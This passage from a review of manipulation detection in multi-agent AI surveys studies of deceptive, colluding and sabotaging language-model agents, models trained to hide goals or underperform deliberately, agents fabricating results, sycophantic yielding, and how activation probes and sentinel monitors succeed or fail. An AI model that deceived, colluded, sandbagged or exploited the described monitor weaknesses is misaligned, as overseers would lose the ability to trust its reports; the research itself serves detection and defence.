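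Averaging over many steps makes the test less likely to mistake the witness for a manipulator. If the witness has news like this in 2 percent of steps and otherwise agrees with the others, its average bias is only 0.02, whereas a manipulator that pulls this hard at every step averages 1. But a manipulator that invents a collapse in 2 percent of steps also averages 0.02. Believing the witness saves the receiver from a crash, while believing the manipulator wastes its time. The test misses this difference because it measures the size of the pull, not whether the pull helped the receiver.

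Influence is also a poor sign of manipulation when the receivers are people. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) measured how much people's beliefs changed in 1,035 conversations with language models, some of which had hidden incentives. Models could learn to detect manipulative strategies, but the presence of those strategies did not correlate with how much people's beliefs changed.

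### A sender that fits no known type

A receiver may notice that it is losing more than it should even if it can't work out how. *Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy with Off-Policy Counterfactual Anomaly Detection* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2024) introduces such a receiver, ℵ-IPOMDP (ℵ is the Hebrew letter aleph). An IPOMDP, or interactive partially observable Markov decision process, is a standard model of an agent that plans while reasoning about what other agents want and believe. Such an agent can reason about others only to a limited depth, so another agent that reasons one level deeper can predict its beliefs and exploit them.

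Their main test was an ultimatum game with twelve rounds. In each round, the sender has one unit of money and offers the receiver a share of it, in steps of a tenth. If the receiver refuses, both get nothing. The receiver believes the sender either makes offers at random or is one of two selfish types, which differ in how much they insist on keeping. Against a selfish sender, the receiver gains by refusing low offers, because the next offer will be better. Refusing a random sender doesn't improve later offers, so the receiver accepts whatever it is offered.

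The deceptive sender poses as a random one. It opens with a generous offer that a selfish sender would be very unlikely to make, so the receiver concludes that the offers are random. The sender then cuts its offers sharply. The receiver's beliefs hardly recover, because a random sender is as likely to make a long run of low offers as any other sequence. Deceptive senders kept 40 to 70 percent more than the receiver expected them to.

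Alon and colleagues added two checks to the receiver's reasoning:

- The receiver simulates many sequences of offers from each type, compresses them with the program gzip, and checks whether the real sequence compresses about as well. A sequence with too many repeated offers compresses more than a random one should.
- It also simulates how much money it would have earned from each type, and checks whether its actual total is in the normal range.

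The second check doesn't require knowing whether any message was true, because the receiver always observes its own reward. Twelve random offers should add up to 6 units, give or take about 1.1. A receiver that has accepted every offer and collected only 3 units has good evidence that the offers weren't random.

Once a type fails a check, the receiver rules it out permanently. If no types remain, the receiver stops using its beliefs about the sender and refuses every further offer. These refusals cost both sides money, so the sender, which can foresee them, has a reason to avoid triggering them. In the simulations, deceptive senders still posed as random but made more varied and generous offers. With one setting of the checks, the ratio of the sender's earnings to the receiver's fell by more than 40 percent.

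The researchers also tried a game in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Only the first player knows which of two payoff tables applies, and it can bluff by opening as if the other table applied. This worked against a simple opponent, but a more sophisticated one saw through the bluff and exploited it. When the bluffer had the new checks, it noticed that its opponent's moves fitted no type it knew and switched to the strategy with the best worst case. Both players then ended up with nothing. The checks protected the deceiver from being deceived because they detect only a bad fit between an opponent's moves and the known types, not which player is in the right.

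A genuinely random sender corresponds to an honest but noisy one, and strict settings often flagged it. The receiver then refused all its offers and gave up an average of 0.5 units a round, even though refusing could not improve the sender's behaviour. No setting worked best against every sender. Alon and colleagues also note that the receiver may overreact when its model of an innocent sender is wrong, and that a clever deceiver can calculate how far it can go before it fails a check, so the checks reduce what deception earns but don't end it.

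### Why weak evidence can backfire

A receiver that knows what a sender wants can take this into account before the sender has made any errors. In Morris's model of a biased adviser, for example, the decision-maker gives less weight to the recommendation that a bad adviser would always make. The same reasoning applies to senders that never say anything false.

Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins (2022), in *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect*, modelled a listener who asks why a speaker chose one piece of evidence over others. For a state of the world *w* and a piece of evidence *u*, the listener's belief follows Bayes' rule:

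P(*w* | *u*) ∝ P(speaker chooses *u* | *w*) × P(*w*).

A number β describes how strongly the speaker wants to persuade. The speaker picks a true piece of evidence at random when β is zero, and always picks the most persuasive one available when β is very large.

They tested the model with a game called the Stick Contest. Five hidden sticks are each between 1 and 9 inches long, and a judge has to decide whether their average length is above 5 inches. A contestant who gains if the judge says "longer" sees all five sticks and shows the judge one. Suppose the contestant shows a 6-inch stick. If the stick was chosen at random and all lengths are equally likely, the other four should average 5 inches, so the expected average of all five is 5.2. But if the contestant chose the longest stick, the other four must be between 1 and 6 inches and should average 3.5. The expected average of all five is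 then only 4.0, so the 6-inch stick is evidence that the average is below 5 inches.

Barnett and colleagues asked 723 people which stick they would expect a contestant to show, then had them judge the contestant's claim. About two-thirds expected the strongest evidence. When people in this group saw a stick only an inch past the midpoint, they rated the claim at 34.7 on average, on a scale where 50 is neutral. People who expected weaker evidence rated it at 50.1 on average. The researchers did not assign people to these groups, so some other difference between them may have contributed, but the result is what the model predicts.

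A robot could use the same reasoning. If a competitor for a corridor mentions only a few boxes near the entrance, the corridor is probably passable, because the competitor would have mentioned anything worse. This can catch a sender that misleads by leaving things out, which a record of false statements can't do.

This reasoning can mislead a receiver that is wrong about the sender. An honest robot that reports the first thing it sees may also mention only a few boxes, and a receiver that takes this as a sign of a clear path will drive towards a real obstacle. A sophisticated manipulator can also exploit the receiver's reasoning. Barnett and colleagues note that when listeners aren't sure of a speaker's motives, the speaker may avoid its strongest evidence to seem neutral.

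### Language models taking advice

*Under the Influence* (Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2026) tested six recent language models on 24 tasks where bad advice is dangerous. In each task, an agent had to reach a safe download through a set of websites that included real malware pages, pick the best of several online listings while avoiding a scam, or choose the one code change that fixed a security flaw. Another model, GPT-5, gave advice at every step. It had the right answer and secret instructions either to help the agent or to mislead it.

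Without advice, the agents succeeded about 71 percent of the time. Helpful advice raised this by 19.9 percentage points and malicious advice lowered it by 40.6. Models that did better without advice were not significantly better at resisting malicious advice. Claude Opus 4.8 lost 75 points on the website task but only 10 on the code task.

The agents could often tell good advice from bad when asked to rate it. Robinson and colleagues had them score the advised action from −1 (harmful) to 1 (ideal) before taking it. The average rating was −0.47 for malicious advice and 0.54 for helpful advice. The researchers conclude that the agents could judge the advice but didn't use that judgement because they trusted the adviser too readily.

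They then tried two defences. One was a warning in the agent's instructions that the advice might be manipulative. The other, which they call a vigilance harness, keeps the adviser's words away from the agent's reasoning. One query extracts the adviser's recommended action, a second rates that action without the argument for it, and a third chooses an action without advice. The harness uses the ratings to update a trust score λ, which starts at 0.5. When the adviser and the agent disagree, the harness follows the adviser only if λ exceeds τ, an estimate of how often the agent succeeds unaided.

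Combining the average changes they report gives approximately these success rates:

| | No defence | Warning | Harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious adviser | 31% | 49% | 67% |
| Helpful adviser | 91% | 76% | 74% |

The harness defends much better against a malicious adviser, but it loses most of the benefit of good advice. With a helpful adviser, it lost 17.2 of the 19.9 points that the advice had added, although Robinson and colleagues say that it largely retains the benefits. An agent that ignored all advice would succeed about 71 percent of the time with either adviser, about as often as the harness does on average.

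This follows from the formulas, which give a trust score of 0.5 + 0.25*v*² after one piece of advice with a positive rating *v*. If τ is 0.7, the harness will overrule the agent only when *v* is above about 0.89, but the average rating for helpful advice was 0.54. Two of the three task types involve a single decision, so the adviser has no chance to build up trust in them.

The experiment also does not include a well-meaning but mistaken adviser. A low rating for the recommended action would reduce λ whether the adviser was manipulative or mistaken, so λ measures how useful the advice seems rather than the adviser's intentions.

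### Spotting a saboteur in a quiz team

In another experiment, language models had to judge whether an agent was sabotaging a team. The data came from *Learning to Lie* (2025), in which 25 teams of three people answered 25 rounds of trivia questions with an AI assistant. The assistant helped for ten rounds and then tried to lower the team's score for the other fifteen. It suggested answers but couldn't take part in the chat, and the players decided how much weight to give each other and the assistant. One version of the assistant predicted the players' trust with a machine-learning model and did statistically significant damage. Another version used a model from psychology, and its effect was not significant.

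When all three players were right, the assistant tended to agree with them, but when they disagreed, it might side with those who were wrong. It therefore lied when doing so could change the result, whereas an assistant making honest mistakes would be wrong mainly on hard questions.

Musaffar, Singh and Bullo (2026), in *Detection of Adversarial Intent in Human-AI Teams Using LLMs*, gave records of these games to four OpenAI models from 2024 and 2025. The models had to say whether the assistant was malicious or was genuinely trying to help, even if it was sometimes wrong. This is the distinction that many of the detectors in earlier sections never faced. Half of the records in the longer samples came from the helpful phase, so guessing would be right 50 percent of the time:

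| Model | Accuracy from ten rounds | Accuracy from five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 82.0% | 82.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 81.2% | 79.4% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 69.4% | 50.0% |
| GPT-4.1-mini after extra training | – | 82.6% |
| GPT-4o | 51.2% | – |

(The 50.0 percent for GPT-4.1-mini comes from a version that did not write out its reasoning first.)

When shown only one round, every model without extra training called the assistant helpful every time. Musaffar and colleagues describe this as a benign bias and compare it to language models' tendency to agree with their users. One wrong answer proves little, so calling a single round innocent is often reasonable, but because these models always did so, they could not have caught a manipulator by judging rounds one at a time, however many they saw.

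After training on 50 single rounds, GPT-4.1-mini caught every attack but also flagged about 18 percent of normal rounds. If those false alarms were independent, a helpful assistant would be flagged three or more times in about a quarter of ten-round stretches. Waiting for several flagged rounds before accusing the assistant was about 78 percent accurate at best.

It isn't clear how much of this performance came from reading motives. Musaffar and colleagues say that the models judged behaviour without access to the correct answers, but the prompt they publish lists the correct option for each round. The assistant attacked in 260 of the 375 rounds in the second phase, so a model that could see the answers may have done well largely by counting errors. However, the researchers say that simple rules don't easily identify the attacks. A fairer test would include an honest assistant that is wrong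 as often as the manipulative one.

Two other studies suggest caution about using language models to judge motives. *Unknown Unknowns* (2026) found that methods for detecting hidden intentions worked well in controlled tests but collapsed in more open-ended ones, and that using more capable models didn't close the gap. *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (2026) found that models attributed less self-interest and less intent to harm to a whistleblower than people did, and more concern for duty and for others.

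### When the motive is hidden, innocent or missing

Often the receiver doesn't know what the sender wants. In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026), an airline customer who is very short of money asks a chatbot whether to take a $150 voucher or a $420 refund. With no sales goal, the chatbot recommended the refund in all 20 trials. When the researchers told it to promote the voucher, it recommended the voucher and gave the customer's lack of money as the reason. The researchers could compare the two versions, but a customer sees only one of them and can't see the instruction that explains the advice.

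A receiver that doesn't know a sender's motive can guess, but if it guesses after seeing the errors, it will too easily find a motive that fits. Suppose a sender makes six honest errors, and the receiver considers 20 possible motives, each of which would be served by about half of all errors. If the motives are unrelated, there is a 27 percent chance that at least one of them fits all six errors. The receiver should decide which motives it suspects first and count only later errors as evidence.

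Honest senders can have a stake too. The robot with the most to gain from a corridor may also use it every day and know it best. A receiver that discounts every report from an interested sender will lose some of its best information, and a true warning will help the sender just as much as a false one would. Only errors can reveal a bias toward the sender's interests, so the receiver has to find out the truth at least some of the time.

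A saboteur, though, may gain nothing that the receiver can see. The malicious adviser in the study by Robinson and colleagues earned nothing when an agent chose a scam listing, because it was only following instructions. A hijacked robot gains nothing from the corridors it closes, and whoever hijacked it may be far away. In these cases the receiver can still check whether the sender's errors harm it more than random errors would. That check fails when the errors harm a third party, such as a robot stuck behind the receiver on the longer route.

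## Reading the sender's internal state

Suppose a language model controls a robot, and its camera tool reports that a corridor is clear, but the model tells a teammate that the corridor is blocked. The model may have misread the tool's output, or it may be lying. Its messages may look the same either way, but its internal state should differ, because only a lying model would represent the corridor as clear. Someone who could inspect that state might therefore be able to tell a lie from an error using a single message.

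### Training a probe

A language model computes several thousand numbers, called activations, for each token of text and revises them in each of its layers, of which there may be 40 or more. The activations summarise the text so far and determine which token is likely to come next.

A linear probe is a small classifier that takes activations as input. It multiplies each activation *h*ᵢ by a weight *w*ᵢ, adds the results and a constant *b*, and converts the total *s* into a probability of deception:

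*s* = *w*₁*h*₁ + *w*₂*h*₂ + … + *b*, P(deceptive) = 1/(1 + e^−*s*).

If there are only two activations, 0.8 and 0.3, with weights of 3 and −2, and the constant is −0.5, the total is 1.3 and the probability is 0.79.

To find the weights, researchers collect examples of a model answering honestly and deceptively, record its activations at a chosen layer and token, and fit the weights that best separate the two groups. They then choose a threshold, such as one that flags 1 percent of honest answers. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) trained a probe on 306 pairs of conversations. Both conversations in a pair contain the same answer from the model, but the user has told it to be honest in one and deceptive in the other.

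This design controls for the wording of the answer, but the probe could learn to recognise the instruction to deceive. Other researchers train probes on true and false statements. *AgentDecept* (2026) points out that factual truth is a different target from deception, which depends on what the agent observed and how it represented that observation.

### Compromised agents in a team

*When Agents Go Rogue* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to teams of language models without training a probe on examples of deception. Its system, AcMAS, records the final-layer activations of agents working normally, scales each activation vector to the same length, and averages them. It then scores a new agent as 1 minus the cosine of the angle between that agent's activations and this average, and flags any score above 0.12.

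The attackers planted instructions in agents' prompts, altered their tools' output, or put false information in their memories. AcMAS caught 92 to 95 percent of the compromised agents and wrongly flagged 4 to 7 percent of the uncompromised ones. In the same tests, the text-based outlier detector BlindGuard caught at most 63 percent of the compromised agents and wrongly flagged at least 30 percent of the uncompromised ones.

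Nobody had attacked the other agents, so the test did not include a separate group of honest agents that had made mistakes. Some of the compromised agents may even have been honest. In one example, an attacker plants in an agent's memory the false statement that J. R. R. Tolkien was born in England, and the agent passes it on. That agent could be sincere, but AcMAS is supposed to flag it.

This matters less than it would for most detectors, because AcMAS shifts the flagged agents' activations towards the normal average and has them answer again, rather than expelling them. Teams completed 98 percent of their tasks this way, compared with 83 percent when another defence, G-Safeguard, cut off the agents it suspected.

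AcMAS can also misclassify unfamiliar work as an attack. When Xu and colleagues built the normal average from common-sense questions and applied it to agents using tools, AcMAS flagged every normal agent. Adding 100 normal examples of the new task to the original 100 made no difference, while adding 300 reduced false alarms to 7 percent. Building a new average from scratch would take only 50 to 100 examples.

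### Agents that refused to collude

*Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* trains a probe on individual agents and combines their scores to find colluding groups. In one test, agents playing blackjack used ordinary-looking public signals to share information about the cards. The best method for each of four models had an AUC of 0.99 to 1.00. By comparison, Claude Sonnet caught 11 of 20 collusive games when given the transcripts and a few examples. The probes transferred only partly to settings where agents had started colluding without instructions.

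In these tests, all of the colluders and none of the honest agents had been instructed to collude. Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, added agents that received the instruction and refused it. Their committees of three to eight agents, all copies of Qwen3-14B, discussed a decision for four rounds and then voted. Some agents had secret instructions to steer the others towards the worse option. The refusers had the same instructions plus a note that they had declined, and they turned down the colluders' invitation in a private channel.

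Mohsin and Rahman built their own version of AcMAS, since its code was not public, and found that it flagged the following shares of agents:

| Agent | Share flagged |
|---|---|
| Colluded | 88% |
| Received the same instruction and refused | 85% |
| Coordinated privately for an honest purpose | 76% |
| Received no special instruction | 19% |

A colluding agent is about 4.6 times as likely to be flagged as an agent with no special instruction (0.88/0.19). It is only 1.04 times as likely to be flagged as one that refused to collude (0.88/0.85), so a flag provides almost no evidence of whether the agent chose to collude.

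The collusion probe from the earlier paper did no better, with an AUC of 0.46 for distinguishing colluders from refusers. Mohsin and Rahman then trained a probe with refusers among its honest examples, and it separated the two groups perfectly. But its AUC fell to 0.61 when they removed the instruction and the private messages from the text before computing the activations, which shows that it had mostly been detecting the instruction and the note that declined it.

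They also gave a group of agents identical instructions and let each decide whether to join, so a probe trained on these choices can't rely on the instruction. The probe separated joiners from refusers in new scenarios with an AUC of 0.98, and colluders from refusers with an AUC of 0.73 after the instruction was gone. The activations therefore contain some information about the decision. However, the best version caught only 45 percent of collusion attempts when used as an alarm with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent.

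A probe that detects hidden instructions can still be useful, because the team's operator may not know that an attacker has slipped an instruction into an agent's input, and the messages may not reveal it. In 57 percent of the attempts, no colluder argued publicly for the worse option before the vote. However, the refusers were honest agents that behaved correctly, so this experiment also doesn't show how the probes would respond to an agent that argued for the worse option because it misunderstood the evidence.

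### Predicting a false report

*Before Agent Tells The Lie* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that had no instruction to deceive. Each agent, again Qwen3-14B, had a task it could not complete properly, for example because a tool was broken or a file was missing. Some agents reported the problem, while others made up a result or a file. The researchers trained a detector on 1,500 runs and tested it on another 500, half of them deceptive.

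The detector uses only activations from before the step at which the agent first reveals what it will do. It averages them across those earlier steps and scores a new run by whether the result is closer to the known deceptive runs or the known honest ones. Its AUC was 0.894 when it used all the earlier steps and 0.904 when it left out the last seven. Only long runs have steps left after that exclusion, so the second figure may reflect a different mix of tasks. Detectors applied from the start of a run had an average AUC of 0.512 after one step, which is close to guessing, and reached 0.800 after ten.

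Li and colleagues then tried to prevent deception by shifting the agent's activations towards those of honest runs whenever the detector flagged a run. The detector flagged 216 of the 250 runs that would have been deceptive, and 121 of these became honest. It also flagged 48 of the 250 runs that would have been honest, and 13 of these became deceptive. The intervention prevented far more deception than it caused, but it led more than a quarter of the falsely flagged agents to deceive the user. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) also found that detecting deception from activations doesn't always make it possible to control it.

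Li and colleagues label runs by behaviour, and their honest runs are truthful reports of failure. An agent that overlooked an error message and sincerely reported success would have made a false report, so honest errors may be counted among the dishonest runs. They say that their results predict behaviour and are not direct evidence of an intention to deceive.

### Sabotage and hidden goals

The largest of these studies avoids the question of intention by looking for statements that the model believes to be false. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) assembled 163,016 conversations in which the text shows what the model should believe. For example, a tool may return one result and the model may report another. They trained several kinds of probe on these conversations, from linear probes to small neural networks that combine activations from many tokens and layers.

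The researchers first tested the probes on agents that had an ordinary task and secret instructions to also carry out a harmful one. After each step, they inserted a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and compared the probe's scores for the answers "yes" and "no". The best probes had AUCs of 0.987 and 0.980 in two sets of environments, compared with 0.977 and 0.976 for the best monitors that read only the agents' actions.

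The innocent steps in this test included those a saboteur took before starting its secret task. The saboteur already had its instructions by then, so a probe that detected only the instructions would have flagged these steps too. This partly answers Mohsin and Rahman's objection, although the test mixes these steps with many from agents that had no such instructions. Neither group consists of honest mistakes, such as accidentally deleting the wrong file.

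In other tests, the visible text could not show whether the model was lying. Hollinsworth and colleagues asked models each multiple-choice question ten times and kept those that a model always answered the same way. They then added a hint pointing to a different answer and tested whether a probe could detect if the model's new answer matched its earlier one. The best probes were nearly perfect on all but the smallest models.

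Of these experiments, this one comes closest to comparing manipulative messages with honest errors. An answer counts as honest if it matches what the model believes, even if the belief is wrong, so the honest group can include honest errors. But the published score doesn't separate those errors from correct honest answers, and the errors are probably few, because models are usually right about questions they always answer the same way.

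Another test used a model that had learned to steer business customers towards a fictional company called Bird Labs and to deny doing so. It behaved normally with customers on a free plan, but when asked about the goal, it denied it to them too. The probe caught 94 percent of the denials to business customers but only 2 percent of those to free customers. It raised false alarms on 2 percent of honest denials. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model may "believe" its denial when it is talking to a free customer. If so, the probe distinguished a lie from a sincere statement with the same content.

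This reasoning risks being circular, because one can always explain a probe's failure by saying that the model believed what it said. When one model trained to do badly at mathematics on purpose denied having this goal, the probe's AUC was only 0.63. The researchers argued that the model might not have known about its goal in that setting. To support this, they added an example of the hidden behaviour to the conversation, and the AUC rose to 0.93. This is reasonable evidence, but producing it for one model takes a lot of work.

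A simpler method is to ask the model whether it answered truthfully and compare the probabilities it gives to "yes" and "no". On the eight models with hidden goals, this did about as well as the probe, with a median AUC of 0.913 compared with the probe's 0.908. It requires the model's output probabilities, which are easier to obtain than its activations.

### Role-play and misleading cues

A language model can play a character whose beliefs differ from its usual ones. Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, had three models answer factual questions as 15 such characters, including a flat-earther and a medieval physician. They counted an answer as a lie if it contradicted what the model says as an ordinary assistant.

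Most earlier probes separated the characters' false answers from the assistant's true ones fairly well. But the instruction to play a character appeared only with the false answers, so the researchers repeated the test with both kinds of answer after the same instruction. They also made the true answer break a formatting rule. If the rule asked for square brackets, for example, the true answer was "(13)" and the false one "[11]". The table gives AUCs for Llama 3.3 70B:

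| What the probe learned from | Different instructions | Same character instruction | True answer breaks a rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Facts following instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Characters with a reason to lie or tell the truth | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| Answers that repeat or contradict given information | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
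| Simple facts, with some instructions to answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

Several probes usually gave the false answer a higher honesty score than the true one, apparently because they had learned to detect whether the model was following instructions. In a team, such a probe could pass an agent that lied because a hijacker told it to, and flag an agent that disobeyed the hijacker and told the truth.

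The last row is von Klinski and colleagues' own probe. Its training data include cases where the model is instructed to give a wrong answer, so following instructions no longer always means telling the truth. They designed the data with these tests in mind, so the perfect score in the last column is unsurprising, but the probe also did well on the characters, which it had not seen in training. Better training data can therefore fix at least some of the problem. There are probably other misleading cues still to find. On another model, Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on all three of the researchers' tests for such cues, but its AUC was only 0.171 when both answers followed the character instruction.

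### Knowing which examples are lies

To train or test a probe, researchers need examples they can label confidently. According to *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026), earlier benchmarks often confuse a model's lack of knowledge with active deception. A probe trained on such examples could learn to detect ignorance and so flag honest errors as lies.

Smith and colleagues distinguish conditioned from tactical deception, which makes labelling harder still. They discuss a model that summarises loan applications for a second model, which decides whether to approve them. Training rewarded the first model for favouring certain nationalities, but a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The first model learned to describe applicants from the disfavoured groups more critically. Its summaries don't show which kind of deception this is. Smith and colleagues raise a similar doubt about models in fictional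 scenarios. A model that plays a deceptive character may only be following instructions, without trying to make anybody believe anything.

One workaround is to look for statements the sender knows are false, as Hollinsworth and colleagues do, since a model's beliefs are easier to establish than its goals. This misses a sender that misleads with true statements, such as the robot that lists three clear corridors and leaves out the fourth. Another workaround is to let models decide for themselves whether to deceive, as Mohsin and Rahman did. Smith and colleagues discuss several such workarounds and conclude that they help, but that most run into similar problems in determining what the model believes and wants.

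### A harmful message that the sender believes

A sender that believes its own harmful message would pass even a perfect lie detector. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (Haralambiev, 2026) compares two small models that both respond with hostility to questions about losing weight. The "Liar" is simply hostile, while the "Fanatic" treats its hostility as a way to protect the user. Haralambiev reports that probes detected the Liar more than 95 percent of the time and the Fanatic hardly at all.

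In one test on Mistral 7B, the probe flagged the Liar 96 to 100 percent of the time, depending on the layers, and the Fanatic 21 to 67 percent of the time. It also flagged the original model, which isn't hostile, 33 to 83 percent of the time. The Fanatic did look about as honest as the original model, but a probe with so many false alarms is weak evidence of what probes in general can detect. It is also hard to know whether a model of this size believes anything about its hostility.

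If the Fanatic believes its message, the probe's answer is arguably correct, but that doesn't show the message is safe to act on. The receiver still needs to check whether the message is true, and someone needs to find out where the belief came from.

### Who can use a probe

Probes require access to the sender's activations, which is available to companies that run their own models and to anyone running an open-weight model, meaning one whose parameters can be downloaded. Mohsin and Rahman note that this rules out teams built on closed models, which can be used only through a provider's interface. Xu and colleagues reply that many teams are mixed, with local open-weight models handling private data and simple tasks, and that a monitor can at least cover those agents. In their tests, extracting the activations and comparing them with the normal average added less than a quarter of a percent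 to an agent's response time.

The operator also has to reset the probe's threshold for each task. When Mohsin and Rahman moved a probe between committee votes and code reviews, it ranked agents almost as well as before, but a threshold set for a 1 percent false alarm rate produced a rate of 2.5 percent in one direction and 4.0 percent in the other. Resetting the threshold requires only examples of honest agents doing the new task.

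An operator who runs the whole team may not always need a probe. If the robot's camera tool returned "clear" and its message was "blocked", the logs show the contradiction, and the operator can use a probe to help decide whether the robot misread the result or misreported it. A receiver dealing with a stranger's agent usually has neither the logs nor the activations. The stranger could send a probe score with each message, but the receiver would have to trust the score as well.

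## Wrongly filtered honest senders and missed manipulators

Whatever evidence a detector uses, someone must set a threshold for how much suspicion is enough to act on. In the example of 100 senders, ten of them manipulative, the detector caught 80 percent of the manipulators and flagged 10 percent of the honest senders. Raising the threshold would flag fewer honest senders but miss more manipulators, and lowering it would do the reverse. Reducing both errors requires a detector that separates the two groups better.

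Signal detection theory measures the threshold and the separation independently. In its standard form, which *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) sets out, the suspicion scores of honest senders and manipulators follow two bell curves of equal width. The sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the centres of the curves, in standard deviations. The bias, *c*, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between them. If *H* is the hit rate and *F* the false-alarm rate, then

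d′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*) and *c* = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)],

where *z* converts a proportion into standard deviations on the normal curve. For the detector in the example, *z*(0.8) is 0.84 and *z*(0.1) is −1.28, so d′ is 2.12 and *c* is 0.22. A positive *c* means that the detector is reluctant to flag. The table compares this detector with a better one:

| Honest senders flagged | Manipulators caught if d′ = 2.12 | Manipulators caught if d′ = 3 |
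|---|---|---|
| 20% | 90% | 98% |
| 10% | 80% | 96% |
| 1% | 42% | 75% |

The best threshold follows from the cost rule for excluding a sender. In this model, the logarithm of the likelihood ratio at the threshold is d′ × *c*, so the best bias is

*c* = ln(odds that a sender is honest × *C*_FA/*C*_M)/d′.

If there are nine honest senders for every manipulator and both kinds of error are equally bad, the original detector should have a *c* of 1.03. Among 100 senders, it would then miss an average of 4.9 of the ten manipulators and wrongly flag an average of 1.6 of the 90 honest senders. The better detector, at its own best threshold, would miss 2.2 manipulators and wrongly flag 1.2 honest senders.

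### A sentinel in a travel-planning team

Gosmar and Dahl (2026), in *Sentinel Agents for Secure and Trustworthy Agentic AI in Multi-Agent Systems*, tested a separate agent that watches the messages other agents exchange while planning a trip. Their test set had 500 attacks and 500 harmless messages, all written by a language model.

A set of four text patterns caught 26 percent of the attacks and flagged 10 percent of the harmless messages. A small language model, Gemma 4 12B, caught 84 percent and flagged 11 percent. These rates give a d′ of 0.64 for the patterns and 2.19 for Gemma. The harmless messages that the patterns flagged all contained suspicious phrases for legitimate reasons. Since the harmless set included quotations of attacks, the patterns might well flag an honest agent that quotes an attack to warn its teammates.

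Flagging a message whenever either Gemma or the patterns flagged it worked worse than using Gemma alone. The patterns caught no attacks that Gemma had missed, but they raised the number of false alarms from 57 to 84, which lowered d′ to 1.95.

Gosmar and Dahl also tuned the thresholds on half of the messages and tested them on the other half. The share of attacks Gemma caught rose from 85.0 to 89.5 percent, and its false alarm rate rose from 9.8 to 13.9 percent. Its d′ was about 2.3 both times, so the gain came almost entirely from accepting more false alarms. Another model, Qwen3 8B, had started with a threshold that was much too strict. Lowering it caught 78 more of the 267 attacks, with only six more false alarms.

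In a separate test, a behavioural check for bursts of messages, repeated probing and unusual message lengths caught 40 of 50 hostile conversations. It also flagged 25 of 50 harmless ones, exactly the 25 in which somebody had a good reason to repeat a question. A robot that keeps asking whether a corridor is still blocked could be flagged for the same reason.

None of these false-alarm rates covers honest mistakes, because Gosmar and Dahl count false and unsupported statements as attacks. If the sentinel flagged an honest agent's hallucination, that would count as a success. The test also contained as many attacks as harmless messages. If only one message in 100 were an attack, about 7 percent of Gemma's flags would be correct.

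### When a user disagrees

A receiver makes the same two mistakes when it decides whether to believe a message. In *Correction or Manipulation?* (October 2026), Basta, Haghighi and colleagues measured both in seven language models. They asked each model questions about law, health, business, computing, science and mathematics, repeating each question four times, and kept only those it answered consistently. For each model, this left up to 150 questions it reliably got right and up to 150 it reliably got wrong.

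A simulated user then challenged the answer. The user pushed a wrong answer when the model was right and the right answer when it was wrong, with the same wording in both cases. The user disagreed plainly, claimed expertise, cited a textbook or repeated the demand up to five times, but never gave an argument.

Here a hit means giving in to a user who is right, and a false alarm means giving in to one who is wrong. A positive *c* therefore means that the model is reluctant to give in. These are the results when the user claimed expertise:

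| Model | Gave in to wrong user | Gave in to right user | d′ | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna Pro | 5% | 56% | 1.72 | 0.73 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 7% | 61% | 1.75 | 0.60 |
| Ministral 3 3B | 62% | 88% | 0.84 | −0.72 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 66% | 88% | 0.75 | −0.78 |
| Ministral 3 14B | 75% | 90% | 0.62 | −0.97 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 82% | 92% | 0.48 | −1.15 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 97% | 99% | 0.23 | −2.00 |

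(The published d′ and *c* include a small statistical correction, so they differ slightly from what the formulas give. Llama's are unreliable because both of its rates are so close to 100 percent.)

Llama and DeepSeek would rank highest in an evaluation that measured only how often models accept valid corrections. Measuring only resistance to wrong users would favor the GPT-6 models and could leave out the fact that they rejected around 40 percent of valid corrections.

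Luna Pro also gives an unusually clear example of a shift in threshold. When the user repeated the demand instead of claiming expertise, Luna Pro changed its answer for 21 percent of wrong users and 83 percent of right ones. Its d′ was again 1.72, but its *c* fell from 0.73 to −0.07. Repetition made the model more likely to change its answer but no better or worse at telling right users from wrong ones.

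Citations did more damage. The user named a textbook without reporting what it said, and the model had no way to look it up. Five of the seven models were more likely to give in to a citation than to plain disagreement, and DeepSeek and the three Ministral models became worse at telling right users from wrong ones. DeepSeek gave in to 55 percent of wrong users who simply disagreed and 97 percent of those who cited a book. Yet the citations contained a clue, because the books were real when the user was right and invented when the user was wrong.

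All the models changed their answers more often when the user pressured them than when the user only asked them to double-check. More forceful wording had little additional effect, and it made the GPT-6 models slightly less likely to change their answers.

Basta and colleagues count any message that pushes towards a wrong answer as manipulation, but an honestly mistaken user would send the same message. The study therefore measures how well models tell right messages from wrong ones, whatever the sender intended.

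### Changing an account

Basta and colleagues also had the models act as customer-support agents. A user asked to change the email address on an account. Company policy allowed this only when a system message confirmed the user's identity. In 10,080 conversations, the user applied much the same kinds of pressure as before.

Five models, including Llama and DeepSeek, never made the change without valid confirmation, and they made it for at least 98 percent of confirmed users. Llama had abandoned nearly all its correct answers under pressure, so giving in on answers did not predict giving in on actions. One likely reason is that the agent now had a confirmation to check. But the policy also told it exactly what to do, which may explain part of the result.

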